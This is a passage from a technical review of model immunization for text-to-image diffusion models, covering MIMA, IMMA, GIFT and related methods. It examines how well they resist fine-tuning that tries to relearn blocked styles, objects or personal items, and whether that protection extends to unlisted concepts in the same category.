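| Test | Measure | Joint | Compose | MIMA | Range for MIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | CLIP | 2.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 3.9 to 14.8 |
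| Styles | DINO | 11.4 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 19.5 to 50.4 |
| Styles | One minus LPIPS | 2.9 | 14.0 | 30.0 | 11.7 to 44.8 |
| Objects | CLIP | 1.6 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 3.0 to 17.3 |
| Objects | DINO | 4.7 | 18.1 | 41.2 | 22.9 to 55.2 |
| Objects | One minus LPIPS | 2.7 | 10.3 | 26.1 | 11.3 to 49.5 |
| Personal items | CLIP | 3.7 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| Personal items | DINO | 13.9 | 10.6 | 19.5 | 13.6 to 28.5 |

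Zheng and Yeh average the gains over groups and measures. For styles, MIMA's MSGR was 18.95 percentage points above Joint's and 10.94 above Compose's. For objects, the gains were 22.59 and 14.82 points, and for personal items only 3.75 and 6.36.

MIMA had the highest score in 27 of the 30 comparisons for styles, 29 of 30 for objects and 19 of 20 for personal items. Compose beat it on DINO for the trio of Kilian Eng, Monet and Tyler Edlin (26.3% to 19.5%) and for the castle, chair and guitar (21.6% to 13.6%). Still, MIMA's large gains over Compose in the relearning tests suggest that changing only the keys and values is not enough.

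Zheng and Yeh report the scores for personal items early in the attack, at the 40th training step, and their curves end at step 60. DreamBooth's original recipe has about a thousand steps, and Kumari and colleagues trained Custom Diffusion for 250 steps on a single concept. Step counts are not directly comparable when batch sizes and learning rates differ, but a patient attacker would probably train for longer. The scores are also averaged over four attack methods, which hides any weakness against a particular one. DreamBooth was the hardest attack for IMMA to resist, and the published averages do not show whether the same is true of MIMA. Li and colleagues later included MIMA in a broader retest and found that immunization weakens when the real attack differs from the simulated one.

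### Recognizing the relearned objects

Zheng and Yeh also ran an image classifier on the output of three object models, each with three listed classes. On average, it recognized the listed objects in 1.93% of the pictures after erasure and in 39.0% after LoRA training without immunization. With MIMA, the average after the same training was 1.42%, so LoRA had recovered essentially nothing. Joint and Compose were much less reliable. With both, recognition was 0.67% in one model but above 22% in the other two.

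This is the clearest evidence that MIMA can block a short list of concepts. A picture in which a classifier can't find a chain saw is of little use to someone who wants pictures of chain saws, whereas an SGR of 30% could mean many things. The result covers only three models and one kind of attack, and MIMA's figures ranged from zero to 4.1%.

MIMA modestly reduced the models' ability to draw other classes. The classifier recognized the seven unlisted objects in 81.7% of pictures before immunization and 77.1% after, with losses of 0.8, 7.3 and 5.6 percentage points in the three models. When IMMA immunized models against a single object, recognition of the others fell by 21 points on average. The comparison is loose because the two experiments started from different erasure methods, but MIMA did much less of the damage that made IMMA look unsuitable for long lists. These results measure what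 the models could draw on request. Zheng and Yeh did not erase any of the seven other objects and then try to teach them again.

### How far the averages can be trusted

Zheng and Yeh fixed the random seed and ran each experiment once. The spread in the table therefore shows how scores vary across groups, but not how much a given group's score would change if they repeated the run. The ten groups in each test also overlap. Monet is in half of the style groups, and the guitar is in four of the five trios of personal items.

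The results for Van Gogh and Monet show why repeat runs would help. The pair had an MSGR of 20.0% on DINO. With Picasso added, the average over the three painters was 46.6%. If Van Gogh and Monet had still averaged 20%, Picasso's SGR would have been almost 100%, meaning the pictures had almost no similarity to a real Picasso. The published curve for Picasso stays far above that level. So the model immunized against all three painters must have resisted relearning Van Gogh, Monet or both much better than the model immunized against only those two.

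Listing Picasso may have strengthened the protection against the other two painters, which would be spillover between listed concepts. But the attack probably changed too. In the paper's sample pictures, the attacker relearned all the listed styles in a single model. If the scores come from the same procedure, 400 training steps had to cover three painters instead of two. The result could also be due to chance. A few more seeds and a score for each painter could separate these explanations.

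It is also unclear how protection changes as the list grows. From pairs to trios of concepts, MIMA's average on DINO rose from 27.5% to 40.6% for styles, but fell from 48.1% to 34.2% for objects and from 20.7% to 18.3% for personal items. The pairs and trios contain different concepts, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of list length and offer little guidance to a developer with a list of seven Impressionists.

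### Groups without a category

Zheng and Yeh tried to block only concepts they had listed. They also grouped the concepts at random. Among the objects, they paired a chain saw with a French horn, a church with a springer spaniel, and a parachute with a tench. A chain saw and a French horn aren't typical members of any ordinary category, so the pair has no obvious third member to hold out for testing. Van Gogh and Monet come closer to a meaningful group, but they were paired by chance, and none of the other six artists is an Impressionist.

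In the released code, the developer likewise types the names of the concepts to immunize against, joined by plus signs. The code also has a switch between "art" and "obj" for the relearning tests, but no way to describe a category such as Impressionism.

Zheng and Yeh wanted the immunized model to remain able to learn unlisted personal items. They measured this with the mean relative similarity gap ratio (MRSGR), which extends IMMA's relative ratio to several targets by averaging the similarity between the immunized and ordinary models' pictures, once over the listed items and once over the others. MIMA averaged 4.7% on CLIP and 16.0% on DINO, and beat both baselines in all twenty comparisons. Joint averaged 2.6% and 6.3%, and Compose about 1% on both measures. Zheng and Yeh take this as evidence that MIMA better preserves the model's ability to learn other items, but the ratio alone, like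 IMMA's version, cannot establish that.

A high MRSGR can be a bad sign for a category safeguard. Suppose the developer lists Monet and Renoir, and immunization lowers their similarity to 0.50. The other concepts are Cassatt, a held-out Impressionist, and Hokusai, whom users should remain free to imitate. If both score 0.90, the MRSGR is 0.40 divided by 0.90, or 44%. If the safeguard also lowers Cassatt's score to 0.50 while Hokusai's stays at 0.90, the average for the other concepts falls to 0.70 and the MRSGR to 29%. The second model protects Impressionism better but gets a lower MRSGR, because the metric treats every unlisted concept as something to preserve.

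This preference also influenced the method, because Zheng and Yeh chose the learning rate and number of passes for personal items by balancing MSGR against MRSGR. Any settings that spread protection to similar items would have scored worse on MRSGR. That was reasonable for personal items, since someone protecting a particular purse has no claim on other people's purses. But the published settings are therefore a poor guide to how much spillover MIMA could produce if a developer wanted it.

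One set of sample pictures shows how narrow the protection can be. Zheng and Yeh used Custom Diffusion to teach an immunized model a particular cat and a particular flower at once. The model drew a black cat that didn't match the photographs and a flower of the wrong colour, so it had failed to learn this cat but could still draw cats. That is the right outcome for an owner who wants to protect one pet, but a developer who wanted to block a whole category would need the failure to extend to other members.

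The experiments on personal items may contain a rough test of whether protection reaches unlisted members of a category. The thirteen items include a chair and a sofa, and one model was immunized against the castle, chair and guitar. To calculate the MRSGR for that model, Zheng and Yeh had to teach it the sofa and compare the result with the ordinary model's. If immunizing against the chair made the sofa harder to learn than unrelated items such as the motorbike, the individual scores might show it, but the paper reports only the average over all the unlisted items.

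## Why might protection spread to a concept that was not listed?

Immunizing a generator against chairs might also make sofas harder to teach, because the generator processes both concepts with the same weights. When a developer changes those weights to make one concept harder to learn, the outputs for other captions change too, and in the simplest layers one can calculate by how much.

### The argument from shared weights

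The key and value matrices in cross-attention are the easiest case, since they are purely linear. Each takes a row vector $c$ that represents a word or caption and multiplies it by a matrix $W$. Suppose the developer wants to raise the model's error on several listed concepts with vectors $c_n$. Let $g_n$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the output $c_nW$, which is the direction in which that output should move to raise the error fastest. By the chain rule, a step of size $\beta$ changes the matrix by

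$$\Delta W=\beta\sum_n c_n^{\top}g_n,$$

and the output for any other vector $c$ therefore changes by

$$c\,\Delta W=\beta\sum_n (c\cdot c_n)\,g_n.$$

The dot product $c\cdot c_n$ is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, and zero when they are at right angles. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine similarity. A step taken against Monet moves the output for Cassatt in proportion to the dot product of their vectors, even if the developer never used a Cassatt. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) gives the same rule for linear regression, where it is exact.

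Suppose the text encoder represented four painters by the invented vectors in the table below, each of length one. The developer lists Monet and Renoir, and their gradients happen to be equal. Cassatt's output then moves by $\beta g$ times

$$(0.6\times1+0.8\times0)+(0.6\times0.8+0.8\times0.6)=0.6+0.96=1.56.$$

The same sum gives 1.8 for each listed painter and 0.6 for Hokusai. Cassatt gets 87% of the change the developer intended for Monet and Renoir each, and Hokusai gets a third of it. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic and are not results from a real model.

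| Painter | Vector | Equal gradients | Opposite gradients | Equal gradients, Hokusai preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet (listed) | (1, 0) | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Renoir (listed) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.80 | −0.20 | 1.44 |
| Cassatt (held out) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.56 | −0.36 | 1.08 |
| Hokusai (permitted) | (0, 1) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |

This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal gradients. If raising the error on Renoir required exactly the opposite movement from raising it on Monet, the two contributions would largely cancel for the listed painters, and Hokusai's output would move three times as far as theirs. Real gradients will lie between these extremes, and they can differ from layer to layer.

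The last column shows what happens if the developer requires Hokusai's output to stay the same. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) proves that if a change to the matrix maps a set of preserved vectors to zero, the outputs stay the same for those vectors and for every combination of them. Here that means deleting the part of the update that acts on the second coordinate. Hokusai's output then stays the same, but Cassatt's change falls from 1.56 to 1.08, because Cassatt's vector also has a large second coordinate. If the developer also preserved a painter whose vector pointed in any other direction, combinations of the two would cover the whole plane and no change would be possible. Real caption vectors have 768 coordinates, so more of them can be preserved before that happens, but the update still has no effect on whatever part of Cassatt's vector is a combination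 of preserved ones.

Most erasure methods of this kind look for one change to the value matrix that compromises between redirecting the unwanted names and disturbing the others as little as possible. Because both aims depend on the same change, adding more unwanted names can disturb the rest more, as *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) points out. A longer list of Impressionists might therefore affect Cassatt more, but it might also affect Hokusai more.

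### Similar to whom?

None of these calculations uses the fact that Cassatt was an Impressionist. If the text encoder had given Cassatt the vector (0, 1) and Hokusai (0.6, 0.8), Hokusai would have received the larger change. Protection spreads more to concepts that are closer to the listed ones in the model's representation, and this closeness need not match art historians' categories. For example, Cassatt made a set of colour prints in 1891 under the influence of Japanese woodblocks, and a caption for one of them might lie nearer to Hokusai than to Monet.

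Shared wording also makes captions similar, even when the artists' styles differ. Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets its caption vectors from CLIP's text encoder, which processes text from left to right, so the vectors for the first three words of "an artwork of Claude Monet" are the same whichever name follows. Any change the developer makes through those words affects captions naming Cassatt and Hokusai equally.

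There is some evidence that closeness between concepts matters in practice. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* cites findings from AGE, an erasure method, that removing a concept mainly affects a small group of related ones, and researchers have observed spillover between hair colours. However, the erasure findings cover what a model draws on request, not what it can relearn.

Beyond the key and value matrices, the network is not linear, and the calculation needs a more general idea of similarity. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) derives it for a network with a single output $f(x;\theta)$. To first order, a small training step on example $x$ changes the output for another example $x'$ in proportion to

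$$\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta).$$

Each gradient measures how much every weight influences the output for that example. Two examples are close in this sense if the same weights influence both in the same way. An image generator's gradients depend on the noisy picture as well as the caption, so two painters could be close because their paintings share colours or brushwork, even if the vectors for their names are unrelated.

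This similarity changes during training. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) explains that the gradients of an ordinary deep network change substantially as it trains. The calculation therefore describes one small step better than a full run, and immunization takes hundreds of steps before the attack adds hundreds more. The similarity between Monet and Cassatt in the original model is only a rough guide to what happens later.

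When designing MIMA, Zheng and Yeh also hypothesized that merging the attacked models would help because it captures relationships among concepts. However, the merge involves only the listed concepts and those whose behaviour MIMA is meant to preserve.

### Changed outputs can be relearned

For these reasons, the immunized model might respond differently to Cassatt's name. But fine-tuning it on her paintings introduces new gradients, which can push the output back toward what it was before immunization.

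In the linear example, suppose the attacker wants the output for Cassatt's vector $c$ to equal some target $y$ and trains $W$ on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert cW-y\rVert^2$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the difference $cW-y$ by $1-\eta\lVert c\rVert^2$. If $c$ has length one and $\eta=0.1$, each step removes a tenth of the remaining difference. If the ordinary model's output starts one unit from the target and immunization pushes it 1.56 units farther away, getting within 0.1 of the target takes 31 steps instead of 22. If the push had been towards the target, immunization could have helped the attacker.

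The developer could have slowed the attack further only by choosing a $W$ that started it from farther away. The attack's rate depends on the caption's vector and the step size, which the developer did not change. Erasure has the same weakness because, as Zheng and Yeh point out, adaptation can quickly restore what a developer has removed.

IMMA and MIMA aim to make training harder, but they simulate attacks only on listed concepts. To protect Cassatt, who is unlisted, they must also make training on her work harder, and a shift in the model's output is not enough. Explaining how this could happen requires an account of what makes training difficult.

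### Condition numbers

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) offers such an account for linear models. Both of MIMA's authors also worked on this paper. It divides a model into a feature extractor, which turns each input into a list of features, and a final layer, which makes predictions from those features. The attacker freezes the extractor and trains only the final layer, a method called linear probing. The developer can therefore slow the attack by changing the features the extractor produces.

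Let the rows of $X_H$ be the harmful examples, $Y$ the correct answers, $\theta$ the extractor and $w$ the attacker's weights. The attacker minimizes

$$\lVert X_H\theta w-Y\rVert^2.$$

Up to a constant factor, the curvature of this loss is the matrix

$$H_H=\theta^{\top}K_H\theta,\qquad K_H=X_H^{\top}X_H.$$

$K_H$ measures how strongly the harmful data extend in each direction. The *condition number* of $H_H$, written $\kappa$, is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. This is the ratio of the curvature in the steepest direction to the curvature in the shallowest.

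A loss with a large condition number resembles a long valley with steep sides. The sides limit how far the attacker can move in a single step, since too large a step overshoots and climbs the opposite slope. A step small enough to be safe makes little progress along the gently sloping floor. With a suitable fixed step size, the distance to the best weights $w^{\star}$ after $t$ steps satisfies

$$\lVert w_t-w^{\star}\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^t\lVert w_0-w^{\star}\rVert^2.$$

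If $\kappa$ is 10, 44 steps are enough to reduce the squared distance to 1% of its starting value. If $\kappa$ is 1,000, the formula guarantees this only after about 4,600 steps.

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if its extractor makes the condition number of the harmful task much larger than it would be with the raw inputs, does not worsen the condition number of the pretraining task, and still allows good performance on the pretraining task. They argue that whether such an extractor exists depends on the angle between the main directions of the harmful data and those of the pretraining data. Both tasks use the same extractor, so if the directions coincide, stretching or shrinking a feature affects both tasks similarly.

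A small example with two features shows why the angle matters. Suppose the pretraining data have strength 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, where strength means the corresponding singular value of $K$. The listed concept has strengths 1 and 9, so both condition numbers are 9. The developer shrinks the horizontal feature to a third of its size, which divides its strength by 9. The pretraining data then have strengths 1 and 1, and the listed concept has 1/9 and 9. The listed concept's condition number has risen to 81, while that of the pretraining data has fallen to 1, which makes the pretraining task as easy as possible. If the listed concept had matched the pretraining data, its condition number would also have fallen to 1.

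The relative strengths matter too, even when the directions coincide. The condition number of a listed concept with strengths 2 and 1 on the same two axes would rise from 2 to 4.5 under this change.

Zheng and colleagues give an exact formula for the singular values of $H_H$, but it holds only in special cases, such as when the extractor's directions line up with those of the data. For data with strengths 9 and 1 along the axes, and an extractor that doubles inputs along one diagonal and leaves those along the other unchanged, the formula gives 20 and 5, but the singular values are about 23.5 and 1.5. The point about angles still holds, because turning the extractor relative to the data changes the condition number.

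### What this would imply for a held-out class

Zheng and colleagues consider one harmful data set and one to preserve. What follows for a held-out class is an inference from their linear setting, which they did not test. Add to the example a held-out class whose main direction lies halfway between the other two, again with strengths 9 and 1. The same extractor has these effects:

| Data | Angle from the pretraining data's main direction | Condition number before | Condition number after | Steps enough to reach 1% |
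|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0° | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Held-out class | 45° | 9 | 29 | 131 |
| Listed concept | 90° | 9 | 81 | 371 |

The last column applies the bound above to the new condition numbers. Before the change, 40 steps were enough for all three. The held-out class gets some protection, though much less than the listed concept. A held-out class with the same main direction and strengths as the pretraining data would instead become easier to learn.

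For the Impressionists, this suggests that Cassatt is protected to the extent that her paintings vary along directions the developer made difficult for the other seven. If the listed painters mainly share a treatment of light on water, and Cassatt's paintings vary mainly in figures and patterned fabric, the attacker could rely largely on features that immunization didn't affect. Adding painters to the list would help if their work covered the missing directions, which more river scenes probably wouldn't do.

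This theory may not apply to image generators, because it assumes a frozen extractor with a single linear layer on top, while DreamBooth and LoRA change weights throughout the image network. The experiments are closer to practice but still involve prediction and classification. In a regression on house prices, the harmful task was to predict sale prices and the task to preserve was to predict lot size. The new method multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 19 and cut the other's to about a twentieth of its original value. A version of IMMA multiplied them by 7 and 3.5, making both tasks harder even though its objective rewarded low error on the task to preserve.

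The same thing happened with handwritten digits. Zheng and colleagues treated recognizing each digit as a task and tried all 90 ordered pairs of a harmful digit and a digit to preserve. Their method succeeded for every pair, while IMMA succeeded for only one. On average, IMMA multiplied the condition number by 4.5 for the harmful digit and by 2.8 for the digit to preserve. Difficulty can spread to a task that the developer did not target, but in these tests it spread to the task meant to stay easy.

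They also immunized two deep image classifiers, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, against photographs of cars and against photographs labelled by country. They again used linear probing as the attack. Their method raised the harmful condition number by factors of 2.4 to 21 and lowered that of ImageNet, the pretraining set, in all four tests. ResNet18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 62.4% after immunization against cars, while the transformer's rose slightly. Each attack used the same data set as the immunization, so no make of car was held out.

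IMMA failed by this measure in all four tests. Relative to ImageNet, it left the harmful task better conditioned than before, slightly in some tests and clearly in others. Yet IMMA does slow relearning in image generators. Either the classifier version differs too much from the original to be a fair guide, or much of IMMA's protection comes from something other than the condition number.

### When a large condition number is not enough

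Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, find a gap in the argument. The bound on the attacker's distance is an upper bound, so it guarantees only a minimum training speed. Even if that minimum is low, the attacker can still train much faster.

Suppose the valley has a curvature of 81 across it and 1 along its floor, which gives a condition number of 81. The loss is 40.5 whether an attack starts one unit up the side or nine units along the floor from the lowest point. With a step size of 1/81, the attack from the side reaches the lowest point in one step, while the attack from the floor needs 186 steps to reduce the loss to 1% of its starting value. The attack from the floor is slower because its initial gradient is only 9, compared with 81 on the side.

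Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on the loss that remains, which does limit how fast the attacker can go. In simplified form, the remaining loss after $t$ steps is at least

$$\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^{3t}\times(\text{initial excess loss})\;-\;(\text{a weighted sum of squared gradients}).$$

The initial excess loss is the loss at the start minus the lowest attainable loss. A large condition number $\kappa$ keeps the first term high, but large gradients can cancel it. To guarantee slow training, the developer needs both a large $\kappa$ and small gradients on the harmful data. This corresponds to starting on the valley floor, a region that Nguyen and colleagues call a plateau.

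The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss and an attacker who uses all the data at every step, neither of which holds in ordinary fine-tuning. Under these assumptions, the two requirements are connected, because the excess loss (how much the attacker still has to learn) is at most the squared gradient divided by twice the smallest curvature. If the gradient is small while the excess loss is large, the smallest curvature must be tiny.

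To create a plateau, their method BECON takes one short trial step down the harmful gradient and measures how much the harmful loss falls. For a step of length $\rho$, the fall is approximately

$$\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert.$$

Training then adds a plateau term that penalizes the fall, and separate terms that enlarge an estimate of the condition number. The tests used language models. In one, a user fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. With ordinary safety training, 23.9% of the model's answers to malicious questions were harmful after this fine-tuning. For this model, the plateau term helped more than enlarging the condition number: the plateau term alone reduced the share to 10.4%, enlarging the condition number alone reduced it to 20.1%, and the two together reduced it to 3.7%.

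The protection wore off when the attacker trained on harmful data alone and for longer. Harmful answers made up 1% of the total after five passes over the data, 27% after twenty and 53% after a hundred. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that a knowledgeable attacker can make a model moderately larger to undo a broad class of defences that slow training. They also warn that simply flattening the loss would allow larger training steps. Their work covers language and vision models.

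BECON's plateau comes from harmful examples that the developer supplies, so the same question about unlisted cases arises. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that protection may weaken when the harmful behaviour differs substantially from those examples. Protection held up well in one test where the attacker's harmful examples came from a different collection and made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data. Harmful answers fell from 11–16% without BECON to below 3% with it. But the developer's examples covered 14 kinds of harm, and the experiment did not leave any of them out. The test is therefore closer to attacking a listed artist, such as Monet, with unfamiliar paintings than to attacking an unlisted artist, such as Cassatt.

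The corresponding measurement would be simple to make for an image generator. One could take a short training step on Cassatt's paintings from the immunized weights, record how far the error falls, and compare this with the fall in the ordinary model, then do the same with Hokusai's prints. If the error fell much less than in the ordinary model for Cassatt but about as much for Hokusai, the plateau would extend to a held-out painter, at least at the start of the attack. Finding out how long it lasted would still require a full fine-tuning run.

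## How is the category's boundary chosen, and what happens to permitted concepts near it?

Hokusai is an easy test of whether a safeguard spares permitted concepts, because his woodblock prints are easy to tell apart from Impressionist paintings. Painters near the edge of the category are harder tests. Frédéric Bazille, one of the three held-out members in the example, worked alongside Monet and Renoir but died in 1870, four years before the first Impressionist exhibition. Paul Cézanne showed paintings at two of the exhibitions, yet textbooks usually call him a Post-Impressionist. A developer who wants to block Impressionism has to decide whether the category includes each of them.

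### Five boundaries and two borderline painters

| Boundary | Bazille | Cézanne |
|---|---|---|
| Names from the exhibition catalogues | Outside | Inside |
| Movements in an art history textbook | Inside | Outside |
| A rule against pictures that look Impressionist | Some pictures inside | Some pictures inside |
| A collected image set, mostly river landscapes | Mostly outside | Landscapes probably inside |
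| Closeness to Monet in an embedding space | Depends on the encoder and cut-off | Depends on the encoder and cut-off |

MIMA uses a list of names. A list is unambiguous, but someone has to choose the names, and the choice may have little to do with any category. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased the styles of 100 artists from a generator. The names run roughly alphabetically by first name, from Brent Heighton to Clemens Ascher, so the list includes Camille Pissarro and Claude Monet but none of the other eight Impressionists in the example.

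A class hierarchy, such as the one behind ImageNet, can cover concepts that the developer didn't list. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) arranges 79 everyday objects under 11 broad classes, with variants such as "small red wooden car" below each object. Erasing a concept should remove everything beneath it in the tree and leave everything else, though in practice the subclasses often survive. Every concept in the tree is clearly inside or outside the erased category, but some placements are awkward. A red bus is outside "car" however much it resembles a red car, and a similar hierarchy of artists would have to put Cézanne under a single movement.

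Policy labels such as "explicit content" apply to pictures rather than names. Developers usually enforce them with an automatic detector, so the boundary depends on the detector's settings. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of erasing nudity by counting pictures with exposed body parts. With one method, the share of such pictures was 13.8% at a confidence threshold of 0.3 but 1.7% at 0.8. The paper's own method, AGE, came second at the lower threshold and first at the higher one. The detector also counted bare feet, which AGE removed less thoroughly than the other methods did. Most policies on explicit content would allow feet, so a higher count isn't necessarily a worse result.

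When a developer defines the category with a collected image set instead of stating its boundary, the training learns whatever the images have in common, which may not be what the developer intended. If the Impressionist folder contains mostly river landscapes, the learned category may exclude Bazille's firmly outlined figures and include a Cézanne landscape.

Choosing a concept's neighbours by closeness in an embedding space requires a measure and a cut-off. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) looks for neighbours in a large pool of names, such as Wikipedia article titles. It keeps the names whose text vectors are most similar to the target's, discards abstract terms and rarely viewed articles, and ranks the rest by visual similarity according to CLIP. The page-view filter could easily drop a minor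 Impressionist such as Guillaumin. Bui and colleagues instead identified neighbours from a classifier's mistakes. They generated 500 pictures of English springers and checked the classifier's ten most likely labels for each. Clumber spaniel, another spaniel breed, was among those labels for 315 pictures, and border collie for only 39.

These measures can disagree. Two painters' names can have similar vectors because the same books mention both, even if their pictures look nothing alike. *GrOCE* (2025) links concepts in one graph by similarity, hierarchy and how often they occur together. This graph might connect Monet to water lilies as well as to Renoir, and a developer would probably want to keep water lilies.

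### What the developer preserves is also a boundary

Besides a list of concepts to block, most methods need something to preserve, and the choice of what to preserve can contradict the intended category.

MIMA sets the boundary through its regularization concepts, which are the concepts it tries to preserve. For styles, Zheng and Yeh preserve the prompt "artwork", which covers Impressionism and all other art. For personal items, they preserve the name of the item's own category, such as "cat" or "plant". This suits an owner who wants to keep one cat private, but not a developer who wants to block all cats, because the method tries to preserve what the listed cats share with any unlisted cat.

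The equivalent for painters would be to list Monet and Renoir and preserve "Impressionist painting". As in the linear example with Hokusai, this would also weaken the update for similar captions, probably including Cassatt's, so the update would act mainly on what distinguishes Monet and Renoir from a generic Impressionist. Protection would then extend less to the other Impressionists the developer wanted it to reach.

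The size of this effect on MIMA is uncertain, since the regularization captions may have little influence on the released weights. The regularization pictures may have more influence, and they come from the same prompts, so they would also favour the whole category.

### GIFT

A later method, GIFT, uses the preserved pictures much more directly. Abdalla and colleagues designed it because they found IMMA too destructive. The developer supplies unwanted pictures $x_m$ with captions $c_m$ and safe pictures $x_s$ with captions $c_s$, and training alternates between the two sets.

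In a safe step, the developer updates the whole image network to lower the ordinary noise-estimation error on safe pictures:

$$L_{\text{prior}}=L(x_s,c_s;\theta).$$

In an immunization step, the developer changes only the cross-attention weights, using the unwanted pictures. Part of the loss simply rewards a large error on them:

$$L_{\max}=-L(x_m,c_m;\theta).$$

This is the approach that spoiled the purse in Zheng and Yeh's test with the wooden pot, where nothing held the damage in check. In GIFT, the safe steps do that job. But Abdalla and colleagues also argue that a large error isn't enough, because a network can give a bad final answer while its inner layers still contain everything needed for a good one. They express this as an inequality about mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

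$$\mathrm{MI}(\text{input};\,z)\;\ge\;\mathrm{MI}(\text{input};\,\text{output}),$$

where $z$ is the activity of an inner layer. If the output depends on the input only through $z$, it can't contain more information about the input than $z$ does. Removing information from the inner layer therefore limits the output as well, but making the output bad may leave the inner layer intact, and fine-tuning can use what remains.

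Their remedy is *representation noising*, which they adapted from language models. While the network processes an unwanted picture, they record the activity $z^{(j)}$ of each layer $j$ and compare it with random noise of the same mean and variance:

$$L_{\text{noise}}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\big(z^{(j)},\epsilon^{(j)}\big),\qquad \epsilon^{(j)}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_j,\sigma_j^2).$$

MSE is the mean squared difference. The noise is drawn afresh every time, so no layer can learn to match it. A layer's average loss is $2\sigma_j^2$, with one $\sigma_j^2$ from the spread of the activity around its mean and another from the spread of the noise. The layer can lower this loss only by moving its activity towards the mean, which erases the differences that carry information. Covering every layer also makes sense because Stable Diffusion's network has shortcuts that let information bypass some layers.

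The full immunization loss is

$$L_{\text{immunize}}=L_{\max}+\beta L_{\text{noise}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the noising.

Abdalla and colleagues also explain why they alternate the two kinds of step. Let $g_P$ and $g_I$ be the gradients of the safe and immunization losses for the cross-attention weights $\psi$, let $H_I$ be the curvature of the immunization loss, and let $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_I$ be the step sizes. The immunization step starts from the weights that the safe step has just produced, so its gradient is approximately $g_I-\alpha_P H_I g_P$. After both steps, the weights are

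$$\psi''\approx\psi-\alpha_P g_P-\alpha_I g_I+\alpha_P\alpha_I H_I g_P.$$

The last term links the two losses, and Abdalla and colleagues argue that it keeps the immunization from working against the safe steps. The algebra is right, but two successive steps on the plain sum of the losses would also produce such a term, so the derivation alone doesn't show that alternating between the losses is better than adding them.

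Unlike IMMA and MIMA, GIFT never simulates an attacker, so the developer doesn't have to guess the adaptation method. But the training includes no test of whether the model has become hard to fine-tune, which depends on how well the noising works.

### What GIFT blocked and what it spared

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5. For objects, Abdalla and colleagues took 26 personal items from Kumari and colleagues' collection and split each item's photographs between developer and attacker. They immunized a separate model against each item, then attacked that model with DreamBooth. On average, GIFT's similarity scores for the blocked item fell between those of an undefended model and those of IMMA, so GIFT protected less well than IMMA. GIFT did better in some cases, such as a tortoise plushie.

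Models immunized with GIFT learned permitted items about as well as the undefended model did, while models immunized with IMMA scored much lower. In the published samples, a model that GIFT had immunized against the tortoise could still learn a particular bass guitar, but one immunized with IMMA could not learn it properly.

IMMA may do more damage partly because it is stronger. If GIFT blocks the target less, one would expect it to harm other items less too. A fairer comparison would weaken IMMA until both methods blocked the target equally, then compare the harm to other items. The curves show that GIFT does less harm, but not whether it is more selective.

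The style experiments covered ten artists, each with 20 generated pictures for the developer and 20 for the attacker. With Van Gogh, GIFT prevented any recognizable imitation until about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce the attacker's training pictures but still couldn't generate the test prompt, a cat in Van Gogh's style. With IMMA, the model produced noise throughout. Abdalla and colleagues count the copying as a success because the model hadn't regained a style it could apply to new subjects. However, their CLIP score measured agreement with the prompt, so it would also be low for a convincing Van Gogh without a cat, which might be enough for someone who only wants more Van Goghs.

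For explicit content, Abdalla and colleagues divided 40 pornographic pictures between developer and attacker, then taught each model both the explicit material and a harmless concept. IMMA blocked the explicit material but impaired the model's ability to learn anything. GIFT blocked it and still let the model learn the harmless concept. Another 1,000 training steps on an innocuous prompt about a barn and mountains improved the harmless results and, surprisingly, strengthened the resistance to explicit content, which they don't explain. GIFT also resisted LoRA in a separate test, although nothing in the immunization was specific to LoRA.

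They name three limits that matter for protecting a category. They immunized each model against only one concept. The method needs a clearly defined, representative set of unwanted images, which may be hard to assemble. It can still harm safe concepts that share visual features with unsafe ones. A tortoise plushie and a bass guitar share very few features, so that example is weak evidence about the difficult cases. For Impressionism, a harder test would be whether a model immunized against Pissarro could still learn Cézanne.

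GIFT's safe set raises the same problem as MIMA's regularization concepts. For the objects, Abdalla and colleagues generated 500 safe pictures per item from "category-level" prompts. If the safe set for one plushie contains ordinary plushies, each training step on the safe set helps the model stay good at plushies in general, so a second plushie should remain easy to learn. This was sensible for protecting individual items, but a developer who used the same method to block a whole category would be training the model to preserve the ability they wanted to block.

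### What erasure does to neighbours

Erasure research has examined permitted concepts near the boundary much more closely. Most of these studies do not fine-tune the model after erasure, so they show which other concepts the weight changes affect, but not whether a neighbouring concept has become harder to learn.

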